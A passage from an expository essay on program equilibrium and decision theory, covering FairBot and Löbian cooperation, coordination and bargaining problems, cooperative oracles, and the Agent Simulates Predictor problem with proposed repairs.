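4. T can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem T proves "P and Q".

Both programs find their proofs and cooperate. The argument needs only lines 1 and 2, which hold however the programs are written, so the programming languages can differ. The formal systems can differ too, as long as both prove everything that some common system proves and that common system can carry out the argument. One FairBot can even use Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, while the other uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that it is consistent.

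The searches can be limited, as with the two programs in Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice*. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that FairBots checking proofs only up to length k also cooperate with each other when k is large enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, Duclaux and colleagues have since verified Löbian cooperation by machine.

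Neither player gains by replacing its FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem to derive an equilibrium in which both players submit FairBot. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2. If one player submits a program that defects instead, it gets 1, because the other player's FairBot then defects too. A program that cooperates gets at most 2.

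Simulation can also work if the programs have a way to stop. Suppose a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that choice. FairBot also cooperates with such a program. If T proves that the program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and the program then cooperates whether or not it simulates FairBot. Löb's theorem completes the argument as before. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) is about such combinations.

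Actual tournament entries can be much cruder. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with Caspar Oesterheld, the host Daniel Filan describes a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which many programs cooperated if the opponent's code contained a certain string, which was supposed to mean "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubts that this quite makes sense, but he thinks such tricks can be better than nothing when a program has little computing power. They seem more promising in the spade-and-club game, where a string could indicate which suit takes A, and neither player gains by including a misleading string because both want to coordinate.

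### Outcomes chosen in advance

Slepnev found the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, but in the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he wrote that solutions of this kind work for different programs only because they privilege one of the outcomes in advance. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. A program could instead defect if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. The same Löbian argument proves that two such programs defect against each other.

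This matters for Dai's game because it has two winning outcomes. Suppose two authors both privilege the outcome in which the spade player returns A and the club player returns B. Their programs follow these rules:

| Label | Search for a proof that | If T proves it | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spade | the other player returns B | return A | return B |
| Club | the other player returns A | return B | return A |

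By the FairBot argument, T proves that the spade player returns A and the club player returns B, so each gets $10. The two programs can have completely different code.

Now suppose the club player's author privileged the opposite outcome. That program returns A if T proves that the spade player returns B, and returns B otherwise. Each player now returns B exactly when its search for a proof fails, so to prove that either player returns B, T would have to prove that some statement has no proof. That would amount to proving T's own consistency, which T cannot do if it is consistent. Both searches therefore fail, and both players return B and get nothing, even though each can read the other's code.

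Simulation has a similar difficulty. Suppose each program returns A with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other player and returns the opposite of the result. If a is the probability that it returns A, then

$$a=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}$$

This is just above ½ when ε is small. The players choose randomly and independently, so they win only about half the time, as they would by tossing coins. They would always win if the program's default were A on a spade and B on a club, but the programmers would have to agree on that default.

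In games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the original game into a coordination or bargaining game over which outcome to aim for. The theory doesn't provide a way to resolve this new game, and Barasz and colleagues list it as an open problem.

### Different payoffs

Choosing an outcome is harder when the players disagree about which is best. In a bargaining game that Slepnev described in 2011, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount it wrote, and otherwise neither receives anything. If one program aims for an even split and the other aims for six to four in its own favour, both may have good proofs about themselves and still get nothing.

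Dai doubted that logical correlation would secure a fair outcome between such players. He suggested that researchers might have to work from the top down, by specifying a fair way to merge preferences and then finding out how to get agents to join. One commenter replied that this would be easy if players could transfer utility to each other, but that otherwise the literature contained a bewildering number of solutions, none of them clearly the best.

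Slepnev was even less hopeful. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he added that for players with different payoffs "we have no foothold at all". Before Barasz and colleagues published their paper, he kept telling people that the approach would lead to "a zoo of solutions" instead of a single best one, and he later said that it had. Demski also thought this outcome quite likely, though he had recently become more optimistic.

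The paper gives some support for Slepnev's prediction. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 2 when it could safely get 3. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof, in a stronger system, that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with itself and with FairBot. But no program, including PrudentBot, can be best against every opponent, because an opponent could cooperate with every program except that one.

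Restricting the class of opponents doesn't remove this obstacle. Barasz and colleagues study programs whose actions depend only on what is provable about their opponent's behaviour. If two of these programs behave differently against a third, some program in the class cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Any useful definition of the best program therefore has to allow for opponents that defect against it but cooperate with another program.

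Slepnev preferred to identify the games that decision theory can handle. His rule for players with a common payoff also applies to games with different payoffs if a group of players can jointly guarantee each member the highest utility it can get. Two stag hunters with separate payoffs can do this by both hunting stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player gets its maximum of 3 only if the other gets 0, so the rule does not apply. He said that trying to reduce game theory to decision theory was like going back from Einstein to Newton.

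### Cooperative oracles

Demski thought that a better kind of oracle might extend UDT1.1's advantages to players with different payoffs. The idea builds on the reflective oracle, which *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced as a foundation for game theory. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether another program returns 1 with more than a given probability, even if the other program uses the same oracle. An ordinary oracle could not answer every such query, because a program could query it about its own output and then return the opposite. A reflective oracle may answer at random in such cases, with probabilities consistent with the program's resulting behaviour.

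The oracle's answers must be a fixed point, meaning that they are correct when every program acts on them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses this to give players consistent beliefs about one another. Each player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the others' strategies, which depend in turn on the others' beliefs. The oracle ends this regress by selecting a fixed point that all the players know. The spade and club players lacked this kind of common reference point. But a game can have many fixed points, including bad ones. In the stag hunt, both hunters hunting hares is a fixed point, as is both hunting stag.

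A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that chooses among fixed points by looking at the players' utilities. Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, gives the example of two prisoner's dilemma players who each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other cooperates. Every probability p from 0 to 1 is then a fixed point. With the payoffs used earlier, and independent random choices, each player expects

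$$2p^2+3p(1-p)+(1-p)^2=1+p$$

The oracle selects p = 1, so both cooperate. The result is Pareto optimal among the fixed points, meaning that no other fixed point would make one player better off without making another worse off. The oracle cannot give false answers or change how the programs respond to its answers.

The oracle serves every possible program, and for any utility function, some program has the opposite one. Any improvement for one program therefore makes another worse off, so every outcome would count as Pareto optimal. Garrabrant refines the definition to exclude spectators. If the two players refer only to each other, the oracle ignores a third program whose utility is higher when they defect.

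A second post, *Cooperative Oracles*, turns this into a procedure for finitely many players. The procedure starts with a group whose members depend on nobody outside it and selects an outcome that is Pareto optimal for them. It then treats their behaviour as fixed and repeats the process with the remaining players. With infinitely many players, the dependencies may never end, and such an optimum may not exist. The definition therefore also allows limits of suitable optima, which is why the results are only nearly Pareto optimal.

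Demski proposed combining a cooperative oracle with players that maximise expected utility, given the probabilities that the oracle reports. These players would always reach a Nash equilibrium, and it would be close to the best available. In the spade-and-club game, the equilibria are the two winning outcomes and one in which both players toss coins. Tossing coins earns each player only $5, so the oracle would select a winning outcome. Both players consult the same oracle, so they would coordinate on whichever one it selected, even if they differed in both their code and their order of suits.

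This does what UDT1.1 does for copies and also applies to players with different utility functions. It does not by itself produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Players would also need a rule such as "match the other player's probability of cooperating". For bargaining games, Garrabrant proposed that each player specify which outcomes it considers fair and that the oracle choose among those acceptable to everyone. He left open how a player should decide what is fair.

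Slepnev once found reflective oracles exciting, but lost interest when he realised they could beat mutual defection only if the oracle had "a will of its own" and pulled the players towards good outcomes. He saw this as another top-down solution. His description seems right, since the oracle makes the choice that the programmers could not coordinate on. Whether this is an objection depends on whether real players could have anything like a shared oracle. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the kind a cooperative oracle would produce, which makes a shared oracle seem somewhat more realistic.

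The theory is also unfinished. The rule for ignoring spectators treats dependence as all or nothing. One reader imagined a third player who must choose which of the other two receives a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility. All three players then depend on one another, and if the third player's utility is the negative of the other two players' total, every outcome counts as optimal again. Garrabrant agreed that nobody had worked out how to handle this. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* notes another gap, which is that the existing results about cooperative oracles use a different setting from the usual results about reflective oracles. Garrabrant stopped his series of posts because a co-author was writing a paper, and he later said he did not intend to return to the subject.

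### A predictor weaker than the agent

A player can also do badly because it has more computing power than the other. In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction before it chooses. He based it on similar prisoner's dilemma cases that Dai and others had discussed, and Slepnev published it in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). The world program is

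```
def world():
    closed_box = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return closed_box + extra
```

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a precise version. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do, up to a fixed length. It fills the box if it proves that the agent takes one box, and leaves it empty if it proves that the agent takes both or finds no proof. The predictor uses set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent uses Peano arithmetic as T, with no limit on proof length. It looks for a proof that one of its actions yields 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

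The agent takes both boxes. Let k be the amount in the closed box, which is either 0 or 1,000,000.

1. The predictor's search is finite, so T can trace it and prove that the closed box contains k.
2. T therefore proves "agent() = 2 implies world() = k + 1,000".
3. The agent never acts on a proof of a higher utility. If it did, world() would have to return that utility, because T is sound, but the boxes don't contain that much.
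4. The agent therefore acts on a proof of k + 1,000. Only taking both boxes yields this amount, so agent() = 2.

The argument is short and doesn't depend on k, so the predictor can find it, using its knowledge that Peano arithmetic is sound. The predictor concludes that the agent takes both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets 1,000. A program consisting only of "return 1" would get 1,000,000, because the predictor could easily prove what it returns.

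The agent goes wrong because T proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 0". This is true because the box is empty, but the predictor would have filled the box for a program it could prove takes one box. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, T could prove that the prediction matched the action, but here it cannot, because it cannot prove that set theory is sound. One commenter suggested that taking both boxes might be correct for an agent that doesn't know this, but was still troubled that T proves a payoff of 0 for taking one box and not also 1,000,000.

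If the agent and the predictor exchange their methods of proof, the agent wins. The agent searches proofs in set theory up to a length limit, and the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The agent can prove in set theory that it takes one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does, and therefore that taking one box yields 1,000,000. It takes one box, and the predictor proves this by tracing the agent's run. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* obtains the same two results for idealised agents and predictors with oracles.

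Choosing a policy does not help in the original version, because the agent receives no observation and a policy is just a single output. A theorem about the predictor misleads the agent. UDT1.1 sets aside its observation before it evaluates policies, but it has no step that sets aside a theorem. T can still prove that the box is empty, and the agent uses that result when it evaluates any policy.

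### Proposed repairs

Nesov suggested that the agent could avoid simulating the predictor by deciding early, after using only a small part of its computing power. The predictor could then follow the agent's reasoning. Slepnev thought this promising but did not know how to formalise it in general. The agent would need to recognise in time that it should stop, but also keep thinking in problems where long calculations are useful.

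Another reader wanted the agent to consider the length of its proofs. The agent could prove that any sufficiently long proof leads to at most 1,000, and then choose based on a shorter one. Slepnev replied that the agent might well prove this, but that its code gave it no way to respond by ignoring longer proofs.

A third proposal, based on FairBot, was for the predictor to look only for a proof that the agent takes one box, and to fill that box if it found such a proof. According to one reply, the agent would still take both boxes unless it also looked only for one particular proof. This restriction on the agent would work by favoring one outcome in advance, which was Slepnev's reservation about FairBot.

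Nesov also proposed a more radical change, which he called a consequentialist formal system. The formal system itself would choose which statements to prove, according to the consequences of proving them. If proving a statement S would lead to the highest possible utility, the system would accept S. As an axiom for each statement S and utility u, this is

$$\bigl((\text{Prf}(S)\rightarrow \text{world}()=u)\;\wedge\;\text{world}()\le u\bigr)\rightarrow S$$

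where Prf(S) means that the system proves S.

To use such a system, the agent introduces a new symbol B that has no other meaning. It returns 1 if the system proves B and 2 if the system proves not-B. Suppose output 1 yields a utility of 10, output 2 yields 5, and no higher utility is possible. A proof of B would lead to a utility of 10, so the axiom makes B provable and the agent returns 1. The system evaluates the consequences of proving something about B, so a refutation of "agent() = 1" no longer makes every conclusion about output 1 true. One reader thought this should work well for Agent Simulates Predictor, because the agent could safely prove what it was going to do.

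The axioms are inconsistent. Let S be "0 = 1", and let v be an upper limit on utility. Since S is false, the axiom's premise must be false too. But world() ≤ v is true, so "Prf(0 = 1) implies world() = v" must be false, which requires that the system proves 0 = 1. The system can therefore prove that it proves everything. Every axiom then reduces to "world() = u implies S". If world() has only finitely many possible values, these axioms together prove any S.

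Nesov accepted the objection. One suggestion was to replace the axiom with a rule that lets the system infer S from the premise but not reason backwards from a false S, though nobody showed that this would work. Even without that contradiction, Dai's two-copy game would be a problem. One statement leads the copies to AB and another leads them to BA. Both outcomes have the highest utility, so the axioms can make both statements provable, although the statements contradict each other.

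### Whether the problem is fair

Some readers thought Agent Simulates Predictor was unfair to the agent. One complained that the predictor has better axioms as well as less computing power. If the agent had an equivalent axiom about the predictor, both systems would be inconsistent. Without its better axioms, a consistent predictor would find no proof of what the agent does. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* objects more generally that the prediction depends on how the agent chooses as well as what it chooses, because the predictor cannot follow an agent that is too complex. In the usual Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends only on the agent's choice. Slepnev also called the problem slightly "unfair", meaning that it lacks easy proofs of what each action is worth.

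A reply described a long series of such problems, in which the predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices. An agent that consistently took one box would eventually get the million, however it reached its decisions. Only its policy would matter, so the problem would be fair in the usual sense. This defends the repeated problem well, but it doesn't cover a single encounter with a predictor that has to rely on proofs.

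Another commenter thought a problem was fair if it captures something about real situations, and noted that Drescher had bargaining in mind. Suppose a human plays Slepnev's number game against an agent that can simulate the human completely. If the agent takes the human's number as given, its best reply to 9 is 1. A human who understands this writes 9 and gets nine tenths of the money, even though the agent predicts far better.

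The same commenter argued that it would be more useful to find a theory that does well on the problems agents are likely to face than to define a class of fair problems. If one theory did well on problems like this one and another did well elsewhere, an agent could identify the kind of problem and then choose between the theories. But in Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent would have to do this quickly enough for the predictor to follow.
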